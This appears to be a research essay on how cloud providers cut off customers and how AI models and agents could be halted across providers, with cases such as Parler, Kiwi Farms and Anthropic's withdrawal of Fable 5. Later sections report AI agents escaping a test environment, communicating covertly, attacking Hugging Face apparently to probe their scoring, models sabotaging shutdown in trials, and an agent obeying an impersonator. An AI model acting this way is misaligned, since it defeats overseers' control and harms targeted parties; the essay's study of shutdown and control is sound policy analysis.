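Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had about 15 million accounts in January 2021, when a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. AWS, which hosted Parler, said it had been complaining for weeks about posts that encouraged violence.

On 9 January AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day, and Parler went offline that night. Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. The judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), another clause let AWS suspend or terminate a customer in breach as soon as it gave notice, and Parler had not denied being in breach.

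Parler's chief executive, John Matze, said the company had prepared for this by never relying on Amazon's proprietary services, and expected to be offline for up to a week. The Register's *Social network Parler dumped by AWS* (2021) pointed out that if this was true, Parler needed only ordinary Linux servers, storage and a simple network, all easy to find. But Matze was less confident in a television interview, where he said Parler needed 300 to 500 servers and had 24 hours to find them and copy everyone's data. He also said every other supplier had refused to work with Parler, including its text-messaging service and its lawyer.

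Parler took about a week to put up a single page with messages of support. One laptop could have hosted the page, according to The New York Times (2021), but Parler still had to find a company to protect it from attacks (DDoS-Guard, in Russia) and another to register its domain name (Epik, in Seattle). TheBlaze reported Matze as saying that Parler had only just recovered its data from Amazon and could now start to rebuild, so it apparently had no complete copy elsewhere. AWS had promised to preserve the data and help with the move. If it had withheld the data, Parler would have had to start the new site from nothing.

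Parler returned on 15 February, hosted by SkySilk, a small company near Los Angeles. WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* reports that the site was very slow, accepted no new users and didn't seem to work on phones. Older posts were missing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021). Apple and Google still excluded its app from their stores. The board had fired Matze after a dispute over how to run the site.

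Several hundred ordinary servers are not hard to rent, so the refusals probably caused most of the five-week delay. Parler's executives said the hosts that turned them down were afraid of bad publicity or cyberattacks. Each company decided separately, and Parler was back as soon as one small host agreed to take it. Portable software made the move possible but could not guarantee that a host would accept Parler.

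### Data that left before the cut-off

The Israeli military's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, seems to have avoided this problem by leaving Azure early. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September it told its employees that it had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services (Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

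By then the recordings may have been gone for over a month. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian article carried by the Irish Examiner, says Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands had held as much as 8,000 TB of calls, and that the unit appeared to have moved them out of the country within days of the first report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment.

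Moving 8,000 TB would take about 74 days at 10 Gbps, and a little over seven days at 100 Gbps. If the unit did move that much within days, it used a very fast connection, several fast ones, or disks carried out of the building. It may have moved only part of the data, if it had copies of the rest. The sources contain no explanation of how the transfer worked.

Microsoft's investigation was slow partly because the company chose not to look at the customer's files. Its investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and emails. Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information the company could not access. Microsoft also discussed the suspension with the ministry and gave it a chance to show that its use was legitimate, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. These are reasonable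 protections for customers, but a customer that knows about an investigation has time to copy its data.

Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that the inquiry ended in June 2026. Microsoft's summary refers to public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor, but does not confirm that it did. It is also unclear whether the surveillance system went out of use, or for how long. The unit lost Azure's AI services along with the storage, and would have needed to replace those services before it could analyse the calls in the same way. Microsoft continued to sell the ministry other services, including help with cybersecurity.

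### When several companies act against one forum

The best measurements of a deliberate cut-off concern Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment of individuals. In August 2022 a member made a false report that sent armed police to the home of a Canadian trans activist, who then began a Twitter campaign to persuade technology companies to drop the forum. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) studied what followed in *No Easy Way Out*, using 10.1 million of the forum's posts, messages from its Telegram channels, and estimates of visits to six of its domains. They think the effort to cut off the forum was probably the most extensive of its kind that the industry had made.

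Cloudflare, whose network protected the forum from attacks, withdrew on 3 September. Activity fell by only about 20%, because the forum was still available at a Russian address that DDoS-Guard protected. DDoS-Guard withdrew two days later. The forum tried other addresses and a third protection company, DiamWall, which also withdrew. The forum was completely offline from 19 to 26 September. It came back for about a month until Zayo, one of the roughly 15 network companies at the top level of the internet, blocked it. Other large carriers also blocked it on and off, and the forum was offline again from 23 to 29 October.

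Carriers had also taken the forum offline for two days in August. In total, it was completely down for about 17 of the 132 days between the start of the campaign and the end of the year.

Its operators kept finding ways round the refusals. They used open-source software to build their own filter against attacks, moved the forum to a hosting company that its owner had founded, and sent its traffic through other carriers. They also had years of practice, because hundreds of hosting companies had banned the forum between 2014 and 2019, and it had since lost its domain registrar and the licence for its forum software. None of these bans and losses reduced its activity overall.

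The campaign cut the forum's posts and active users by about half. Around 87% of casual members left, but half of the most active members stayed. The publicity also attracted about 1,500 newcomers, whose posts were at first more abusive than those of existing members. Vu and colleagues consider the campaign a possible success if it was meant to hurt the forum, but a clear failure if it was meant to shut it down. The forum's activity returned to its earlier level sometime in 2023, although the forum then moved mainly to the dark web, which requires special software to visit.

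Most of these companies blocked access to the forum but did not stop it from running. Protection services and carriers don't control a forum's servers, and the owner kept all the data throughout. A week without visitors disrupts a forum far more than it would disrupt an agent that doesn't need visitors.

The forum's opponents also lost interest sooner than its operators did. Their campaign peaked at almost 900 tweets a day on 25 August, but a few weeks later there were fewer than 100 a day, and soon almost none. When the forum went completely offline, the activist declared it dead and announced a move to the next campaign. The forum was back within days. A provider only has to close an account once, but keeping a determined customer offline means watching for its return and persuading each new host to drop it, possibly for years.

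Suppliers of certificates for dark-web addresses were harder to replace, because only two organisations issued them. In May 2023 one of the two, Harica in Greece, announced that it would revoke the forum's certificate. It postponed the decision a day later, after someone pointed out how few alternatives there were. If both issuers had refused, the forum could not have bought such a certificate elsewhere, although it might still have run without one.

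### Police action against criminal services

Unlike suppliers, police can seize servers and arrest people, but Vu and colleagues cite studies in which the results were also often temporary. After the FBI closed Silk Road, an online drug market, its trade spread to several smaller markets. RaidForums, a site used by criminals, had at least three successors after police seized it in 2022. Police action against services that rent out denial-of-service attacks cut the number of attacks significantly, but the market soon recovered.

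In these cases, however, activity often recovered without anyone redeploying the original workload. Silk Road's customers went to other markets, run by other people with their own software. The seizure may have permanently stopped the original workload but done little to reduce the trade. Officials who want to stop a particular AI agent could consider a similar result a success. Stopping one copy would achieve much less if the danger comes from a model that many people can download.

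Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled by an operator, are closer to redeployment. Vu and colleagues note that when police and companies acted jointly against botnets, some operators resisted by quickly sending out new software. The hijacked machines stay in place, so the operator only has to regain control of them. An AI agent with access to machines that its opponents haven't found would have a similar advantage.

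Vu and colleagues conclude that separate court orders against each service provider are unlikely to be very effective unless the authorities can also stop the people who maintain the service, whether by arrest, a court order or some other deterrent. This fits Kiwi Farms well, because a committed owner repaired the site after each disruption, but it fits drug markets less well, because someone else can start a new one. Stopping the maintainers might not be enough if the software can redeploy itself.

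### A deleted pension fund

Providers also cut customers off by accident. In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted without warning a large part of the computing environment of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with 647,000 members. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google staff had left one setting blank when they created that part a year earlier. The blank setting defaulted to a one-year term, and the system deleted it when the term ended.

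UniSuper had duplicated its systems, but the deletion removed both copies because they belonged to the same subscription. UniSuper and Google said in a joint statement that the copies were in two geographies (UniSuper, 2024), but Google later said they were in two zones (separate groups of data centres) within one region.

The two explanations also differ about what saved the data. According to the joint statement, backups at another provider limited the loss and made the restoration much easier. Google credits backups in its own storage service, which the deletion had not touched, and backup software from another company. Both sets of backups may have helped. But if Google had suspended UniSuper's whole account, it would also have locked the backups in its own storage, and UniSuper would have depended on the other provider's copies.

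UniSuper's disruption lasted nearly two weeks, according to ITPro's *‘Multi-cloud all the way’*. Some online services for members were due back after about one week (iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted*). Gokhale's script restored a blog in ten minutes, while UniSuper's recovery took far longer even with good backups and Google's engineers working with it around the clock. UniSuper had hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications, and the engineers had to restore the network and security settings as well as the data. A similar organisation rebuilding at an unfamiliar provider, without help from the old one, would probably take longer.

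UniSuper had backups outside Google but still restored its systems on Google Cloud. Railway, the hosting company whose account Google suspended by mistake in 2026, also waited for Google to restore it. When a provider admits a mistake and is working to correct it, staying is usually quicker than moving to another provider.

### How many customers switch during an outage?

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's northern Virginia region disrupted many of the company's services. It began in the system that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) puts the event at about 14 and a half hours. DynamoDB's error rates were elevated for just under three hours, and some load balancers had connection errors from 5:30 in the morning until after 2 in the afternoon the next day.

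A customer would have found it hard to decide whether to move to another provider. An engineer who started rebuilding on Google's cloud at 2 a.m. would have seen the database recover 40 minutes later and might have stopped, but other services were failing later that morning. Moving at once would have helped a company that could finish in an hour, but one that needed a day would have done better to wait.

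The fault also affected launches of new machines (InfoQ, 2025), so a customer with a warm standby in the same region might have had trouble expanding it. Afterwards, engineers debated whether to use more AWS regions or leave the public cloud.

There seems to be no public count of the customers who switched to another cloud during the outage. Probably very few did. Fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a normal year, according to the CMA, and most of AWS's smaller customers have no second large provider. Customers with a live copy elsewhere could redirect their traffic without changing provider, so a count of switchers would not include them.

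The damage in the Gulf in 2026 gave customers a much better reason to move. At the start of March, drones directly hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Fortune (2026) that Amazon generally arranges its services so that if one data centre is lost, others nearby take over with little disruption. This time several were damaged at once, and the usual redundancy failed (Christian, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, 2026).

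After further strikes, AWS expected repairs to take months. Tom's Hardware quotes AWS advising customers of its UAE region to move whatever they could still reach to other regions and restore the rest from remote backups. Some workloads in the UAE region still ran normally. During the war, AWS also asked customers to continue moving to other locations, according to CRN's *AWS Data Center ‘Disrupted’ By Drones In Middle East*.

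AWS was recommending its own regions in other countries, where customers could keep their accounts, tools and most of their Terraform files. Some may have gone to a competitor instead, but they had little need to. Customers needed sufficiently distant backups to recover from the Gulf strikes and had to wait out the outage in Virginia, but neither event required many of them to rebuild at another company.

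### Why some returned sooner than others

The table gives the time until a useful service returned. For cases with several cut-offs, it covers the longest or best-documented interruptions.

| Case | Who acted | Notice | Time down | Where it went | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Amazon, then a name service, a French host and payment companies | None reported | Several hours after Amazon's removal; six hours after losing its domain name | Hosts in Sweden and France | 80–90% of revenue for two months |
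| Parler, 2021 | AWS; Apple and Google removed its app | About a day | Five weeks | SkySilk | Older posts at relaunch, and its phone app |
| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Protection companies, carriers and others | Little or none in most cases | Two outages of about a week | Its owner's hosting company | About half its activity, at first |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft | Seven weeks from the first news report | Unknown | Reportedly planned to use AWS | Some Azure storage and AI services |
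| UniSuper, 2024 | Google, by mistake | None | About a week for the first services; nearly two weeks in all | Back to Google Cloud | Some data, possibly very little |
| AWS in Virginia, 2025 | Nobody; a software fault | None | Up to 14.5 hours | Most customers probably waited | Service during the outage |
| AWS in the Gulf, 2026 | Iranian drones and missiles | None | Months for the damaged regions; less for customers with remote backups | Mainly other AWS regions, if customers took AWS's advice | Access to anything without a remote backup |

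Some kinds of preparation helped more than others. WikiLeaks could return to a host it had used before. Unit 8200 apparently moved its data while it still had full access. Parler had portable software but no second host and apparently no full copy of its data, and it began looking for both only after AWS had given notice. Its engineers may have done their part well, but finding a company willing to do business with Parler was harder than the technical problem it had prepared for.

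The number of possible hosts also depends on the size of the workload. Almost anyone with a spare server could host a copy of the WikiLeaks cables. Parler needed several hundred servers, which fewer companies could provide, and its site was slow even after it found a host. None of these customers needed thousands of connected AI chips. A company running a very large model would have far fewer possible hosts, so a few refusals might keep the model offline for longer than Parler was, even if its owner had the weights and all the other necessary files.

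We can't estimate how often a halt lasts from these cases, because they are mostly famous. Reporters and researchers followed WikiLeaks, Parler and Kiwi Farms partly because their owners fought back in public. A small business that closes after losing its account, or a spammer who gives up, rarely makes the news. Counting only famous cases makes redeployment look more common than it is.

Publicity may also have made these sites easier to keep offline than a private workload would be. WikiLeaks, Parler and Kiwi Farms all needed the public to find them, which let opponents identify each new host and put pressure on it. On the morning Parler returned, anyone could see from the website's technical data that SkySilk was supporting it. A training run or an AI agent can run without a publicized address. If its owner opened an account under another name, the new provider might not know it had a reason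 to refuse.

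## Who can stop every copy, and what if nobody in charge does?

The translation company could stop all its own copies within minutes. Its engineers have logins at AWS and Google and keys to the server room, and they know where every copy is. No provider has all of these. If a workload depends on a hosted model, the model's developer can also disrupt it across providers by withdrawing the model from every cloud that sells it. Anthropic did this on a Friday evening in June 2026, under orders from the US government.

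### How Anthropic withdrew two models from every cloud

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Anyone could buy Fable 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its requests and passed risky ones about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it.

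Customers could get Fable 5 directly from Anthropic or through several other companies. AWS offered it through Bedrock, its own catalogue of models, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and AWS bills for (AWS, 2026). Gerstenhaber (2026) announced in *Claude Fable 5* that Google Cloud was selling it too. Microsoft offered it through its Foundry service, and GitHub through Copilot, a programming assistant.

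On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials tried for hours early the next day to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and failed. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Both were still available when the deadline passed.

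Anthropic received a written export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. If it had already verified customers' identities before serving them (know-your-customer checks), it might have been able to keep serving some Americans.

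At 9:26 p.m., AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). Willison (2026), a software developer, was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute through Anthropic's own API. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m., and the next request failed at 9:59.

Anthropic made the decision, but other companies carried out part of it. AWS revoked access on Bedrock at Anthropic's request, and GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout Copilot after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS, so it could presumably switch that service off itself. Google and Microsoft don't seem to have published similar notices, so it is unclear who made the change on their clouds. Customers there evidently lost access too, because Anthropic later promised to restore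 it.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and a user confirmed the same day that it was working on Bedrock again (Classmethod, *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

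Several clouds sold Fable 5, but that did not protect its users when its developer halted it. Customers couldn't rebuild it at another provider because they had never had the weights. By contrast, opponents of the forum Kiwi Farms had to persuade one company after another to drop it, and its owner kept everything needed to bring it back.

The government still took about nine hours to get the models withdrawn after its 1 p.m. call. Anthropic had no written order for over four of those hours and disagreed with the decision throughout. The technical work was probably a small part of the delay.

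Anthropic withdrew the models without deleting their weights, so it could easily bring them back. The government had barred only foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American staff could lawfully have kept using the models, and some copies may have kept running inside the company.

### An agent's program and its model

After Fable 5 was withdrawn, many AI agents that used it probably continued on another model. The error message Willison received recommended Opus 4.8 instead, and an engineer could have switched an agent to that model by changing a line or two of its settings.

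An AI agent has two main parts, a model and an ordinary program, which usually run on different companies' servers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that a model asked to send an email only produces a request to send it. The program, which has access to the email account, reads the request and sends the message. Anyone who controls the program or its accounts can therefore stop the email, whatever the model produces.

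Suppose the translation company has an agent that emails price quotes to clients. Its program runs on a small machine at Google and uses Claude through AWS. If Google stops the machine, Claude still answers everyone else, and the company can restart the program somewhere else. If Anthropic refuses the agent's requests, the program keeps running. It can finish sending emails Claude has already written, and then perhaps switch to another model.

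Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, identifies six sites at which someone could halt an agent:

| Site | Who usually controls it | What may continue after a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | The company using the agent | Attempts to do the same task with another tool |
| The program's server | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider | The model, and a new copy of the program elsewhere |
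| The model's servers | The model's developer | The program, with some tasks already under way |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover buying them, not running them |
| The power supply | The utility or the data centre | Anything running at another site |

Halting the agent at any of these sites doesn't undo what it has already done. The emails have gone out, and someone has to cancel any orders or payments separately. Perez also warns that cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need to find out what the agent did. Those logs may be the only record of copies it started elsewhere, so it usually makes sense to save them before switching anything off.

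Using several providers adds more of these sites. Suppose the quoting agent's program runs on both Google and AWS, and each copy can use either Claude or OpenAI's GPT. The agent works as long as at least one copy of the program and one model are available, so its minimal cut sets are {Google copy, AWS copy} and {Claude, GPT}. Buying Claude from a second cloud as well would help if the first cloud had an outage, but not if Anthropic withdrew Claude from both.

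### When the owner won't act

Anthropic eventually complied with the government's order. If it had kept refusing, officials would have had to approach each cloud provider separately. AWS, Google and Microsoft could each have stopped selling Fable 5, but Anthropic would still have had its own website and API, which it can run on machines from several suppliers.

Amazon alone could not have taken Fable 5 offline everywhere, even though it had discovered the problem, sold the model through Bedrock and was Anthropic's primary cloud provider. It could have removed the model from its catalogue and, as a drastic step, stopped the machines it rented to Anthropic, but Anthropic could still have served some customers from its capacity at Google. Only Anthropic or the government could get the model withdrawn everywhere.

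Developers may give in to pressure before anyone compels them. Perez notes that in the same month OpenAI delayed releasing its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, despite objecting. But a large company with a reputation, staff and government contracts to protect has more to lose by refusing than the owner of Kiwi Farms did, and an anonymous customer with a stolen credit card has even less to lose.

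Perez also examined 1,213 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. When a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the type of harm. In cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased decisions, someone usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. In cases involving physical harm or AI agents, people mostly lacked the technical means. Two language models from rival companies classified the incidents, and the database covers only reported incidents, so the 80% figure is a rough guide at best. The findings still suggest that giving officials the power to order a shutdown would often not be enough to stop an agent.

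### When the owner has lost control of the accounts

An owner who wants to stop a workload may no longer be able to log in. Perez describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

If something similar happened to the translation company, its engineers would have to ask each provider for help. Google can suspend the account no matter who has the password, but it would first need proof that the request came from the company. The engineers would then have to repeat the process at AWS. This might take an hour if the company had arranged emergency contacts in advance, and it could take days otherwise. The engineers also couldn't ask providers to close accounts they didn't know about, which was the problem in the Brown University scenario, where the agent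 had created credentials that nobody had listed.

The display-name case also shows the danger of making shutdown too easy. A stranger who can give a convincing stop command can use it to sabotage a business. Perez therefore recommends that the system check who is giving the command and whether they have the authority to give it, without involving the agent.

### When the owner doesn't know

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Perez describes what happened, drawing on OpenAI's later technical report and an independent investigation. OpenAI meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not change. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

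The agents then broke out of the test environment onto the open internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models and datasets. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

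Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it couldn't have asked OpenAI to stop them because it didn't know they were OpenAI's. OpenAI had far more power over the agents, since it ran the test and the models, but it didn't know they were responsible for the attack. If the agents had moved on to another target during those four days, that target would have had to detect and stop them itself.

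This case was relatively easy in other ways, because OpenAI had every reason to stop the agents once it knew what they had done, and it controlled the models they relied on. If a small company had instead been running the agents from accounts with three cloud providers, investigators would have had to trace the attacking machines to each provider and ask which customer was renting them. A provider that found and closed the account it hosted might not have known that the other two existed.

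In this incident, the shared store was also a possible site for a halt, though it isn't among Perez's six. Blocking the agents' access to it might have made it much harder for them to coordinate, even if each agent kept running. Perez found no existing rules that cover such a channel.

### If an AI system arranges its own redeployment

In the cases described so far, people decided whether to restart a workload. An AI agent that could rent machines and copy itself to them wouldn't need to wait for a person to decide. People spent an hour of the 95-minute move described earlier deciding whether to go ahead, and an agent could skip most of that hour. Vu and colleagues thought it necessary to stop the people who maintained Kiwi Farms, but stopping the people who maintain an agent might not prevent its return. The agent's owner might also not know where all the copies were.

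Perez cites a study by Schlatter and colleagues that used more than 100,000 trials to test whether 13 models would resist being switched off. To finish a task, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when this instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, than in the user's message.

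In these trials, the task directly conflicted with the shutdown. Chen and colleagues tested more ordinary situations and found a misalignment rate of about 16% in scenarios about resisting shutdown, one of the lowest rates in their benchmark. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies, and newer models may behave differently.

Resisting a shutdown is also much easier than setting up a working copy at another company. The agents in the July incident went further than the models in these experiments by escaping a test environment, coordinating with each other and breaking into another company's systems. But Perez doesn't describe them copying their model to Hugging Face or anywhere else. If the model stayed on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could have stopped all 1,200 agents by switching it off.

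*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that copies could spread too widely to stop. Its author wrote it after officials at the UK Foreign Office asked the question in its title. Good engineers try to build systems with no single point of failure, which also means that no single switch turns them off. A system that copies itself is even harder to stop, because it can replace lost copies while people search for the rest. The author thinks that licensing and monitoring computing resources might help, but would probably come too late if an AI system is already replicating.

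The main counterargument is that large models need specialised chips, which are traceable. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) regard computing power as the main point where governments could intervene. They propose tracking chips from the factory, concentrating them in registered data centres and inspecting those sites. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

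The strength of this argument depends on the size of the model. The table shows how much memory three models need for their weights, given the number of bits per parameter. The machines listed are estimates, and a running model also needs some memory beyond its weights.

| Model | Memory for the weights | A machine that could run it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
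| 70 billion parameters at 4 bits | 35 GB | A powerful desktop computer |
| 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 1,128 GB in total |

A single copy of the trillion-parameter model therefore needs only one server, although an expensive one. Many providers rent out such servers, so one copy could easily go unnoticed among their ordinary customers' workloads. A thousand copies would need about 8,000 of these chips. Somebody would have to pay for them, and the providers would be much more likely to notice.

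An agent that uses someone else's hosted model needs no such server, but the model's developer can refuse its requests. To escape that control, the agent would have to steal the model's weights, which developers try to guard, or switch to a model it can run itself.

So large models probably can't yet spread across the internet as easily as a computer virus. But investigators could use the chips to find the copies only if somebody was tracking those chips. Barnett and colleagues say governments could follow chip shipments and inspect data centres with existing technology. They rate chips that report their own location as much less ready, along with ways to monitor or restrict consumer computers. Tracking data-centre chips will be much less useful if smaller models become capable enough to do the same damage. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave consumer computers alone, but acknowledge that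 this may not be possible if advanced models have already spread or need very little computing power.

### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up the kind of control that Anthropic used in June. Everyone who downloads the file has a complete copy and can run it without contacting the developer again. The developer can delete the original, and a site such as Hugging Face can remove its copy, but these steps only make new downloads harder. Perez surveyed forty sets of AI rules and found none addressed to the sites that distribute models.

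A provider can still halt a workload that uses downloaded weights, as it can any other program on its machines. But no company can stop the model everywhere, because nobody has a full list of who has it and some people run it on their own computers. Barnett and colleagues say that preventing the use of a powerful model becomes very difficult once its weights are public, and most of the plans they assess for halting dangerous AI rely on limiting such releases. Other safeguards might be possible, such as models that run only on particular chips or that users can't retrain for dangerous purposes, but Barnett and colleagues consider both at an early stage.

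Downloadable models may also limit what a government achieves by withdrawing a hosted one. After the June directive, Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Every model it tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of exploiting a software flaw. These included Kimi K2.7, made by Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. If Anthropic is right, someone who wanted help with that task could still have got it during the weeks Fable 5 was unavailable.

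Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. The two views are compatible, since other models could do what was in the report, while officials may have worried that the same technique would unlock abilities that only Mythos had. Withdrawing Fable 5 could reduce the danger of someone unlocking those abilities, but not the danger from what other models could do.

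Businesses have a legitimate reason to keep a downloadable model as a standby. If the translation company's quoting agent had relied entirely on Fable 5, it would have stopped working until an engineer switched it to another model. With a downloaded model in its own server room, the company could have kept sending quotes even if every AI developer had refused to serve it. A person running a harmful agent could do the same, and officials would then have to find the machines it runs on.

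## What would providers have to do together?

When a workload's owner refuses to stop it and no developer can withdraw its model, someone has to get every provider that hosts a copy to act. How closely the providers must coordinate depends on how quickly the workload can return and on whether a provider that closes a customer's account keeps refusing that customer. Any provider can close an account, but providers mostly lack a way to tell when they share a customer with a competitor.

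### A simple model of timing

The model below is an original simplification, not an established result. Suppose several providers each run a copy of the same workload, and provider *i* halts its copy at time *t*ᵢ. The spread of the halts, *s*, is the time between the earliest and the latest:

*s* = latest *t*ᵢ − earliest *t*ᵢ

The recovery time, *r*, runs from the earliest halt until a new copy is working on a new account.

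Suppose first that each provider closes the owner's account once and doesn't recognise the owner when they sign up again. The owner can then return immediately to the provider that acted first. Let *r* be the time from the first halt until the new copy starts working, and *s* the time from the first halt until the last old copy stops. If *s* is longer than *r*, the new copy is running before the last old one stops, so the workload never stops completely. If *s* is shorter than *r*, the whole workload stops for *r* − *s*.

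For example, a small AI agent might run on AWS, Google and Azure, with an owner who can rebuild it in ten minutes. AWS closes the agent's account at 12:00, Google at 12:06 and Azure at 12:25. A replacement is running at AWS by 12:10, so the agent is never completely offline. If Azure had acted at 12:08, the agent would have been offline for two minutes. If all three had acted at the same second, it would have been offline for ten. Better timing can therefore keep the agent offline only for as long as the owner needs to rebuild it. To stop it for good, the providers also have to turn the owner away at every new attempt.

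Providers have much more time to agree when a workload is large. If the owner of a very large model needs 30 days to find enough chips, the providers can take three days to agree and still keep the model offline for 27.

Now suppose each refusal lasts, because the provider recognises the workload and won't run it under any account. The agent has one running copy, which its owner moves whenever a provider refuses it. AWS refuses on Monday, Google on Wednesday and Azure on Friday, and no other provider will take it. The agent is offline for ten minutes on Monday, ten minutes on Wednesday, and permanently from Friday. The refusals are spread over four days, hundreds of times the recovery time, but the halt still succeeds. The delay does matter to the agent's victims, because the agent was running for nearly all of those four days.

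When refusals last, the outcome depends on how many willing hosts are left. For the largest training runs, *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) assumes that fewer than ten providers have the capacity. To keep a small agent offline, a great many small hosting companies would have to refuse it too. An owner with suitable machines, like the owner of Kiwi Farms, can self-host even if every hosting company refuses.

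### When some of the capacity is gone

One provider acting alone can badly disrupt a workload that needs many machines. Suppose a company serves a very large model using providers A, B and C, which supply 50%, 30% and 20% of its capacity. If A halts its share, the company has 50% left, plus whatever spare capacity the other two will sell it. The table assumes that each provider still serving the company could sell it another 10%.

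| Providers that halt | Capacity left at once | After buying all the spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| B | 70% | 90% |
| A | 50% | 70% |
| A and B | 20% | 30% |
| A, B and C | 0% | 0% |

B and C could therefore make A's halt more effective without halting anything themselves, by declining to sell the company more machines. The company would then stay at 50% of its capacity. A provider might agree to this on weaker evidence than it would need for a halt, because the model's existing customers would notice little if the suspicion turned out to be wrong. Refusing sales would not help against a small agent, which needs hardly any capacity.

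A training run that used A's chips as one connected group would simply stop, however much capacity B and C still supplied.

### A joint halt, step by step

Suppose hospitals complain to AWS that machines in its data centres are breaking into hospital systems, and investigators suspect that the agent responsible also runs at Google and Azure. The table lists what the three providers would need to know at each step.

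| Step | Information needed | Who has it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the harm | Signs of an attack, and the account behind it | Victims see the attack; the provider knows the account | Nobody connects the two |
| Recognise the workload elsewhere | Something that identifies it at every provider | Each provider knows only its own customers | A missed copy, or an innocent customer who seems to match |
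| Authenticate the request | Who is asking, and what they are entitled to ask | The sender, and whoever keeps the list of contacts | A forged or mistaken request |
| Act | Everything the workload has started or scheduled | The owner, and each provider in part | Stopping one copy starts another |
| Verify | What is still running, and which logins still work | Each provider, for its own machines | Copies on machines nobody checked |
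| Preserve evidence | Logs, disks and the contents of memory | The providers and the owner | The shutdown erases them |
| Decide on resumption | Whether the cause has gone | Investigators and the owner | One provider resumes too early, or nobody lets an innocent customer back |

Recognizing the workload is technically the hardest step. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) rate closing a known customer's account as highly feasible. But they say a provider cannot currently refuse a particular model wherever it appears without looking at customers' code or data, which providers normally promise not to do. AWS would therefore have to name the customer to Google, which would then search its own accounts. Ansari points out that each provider keeps its own billing and maintenance records, and that nothing links them.

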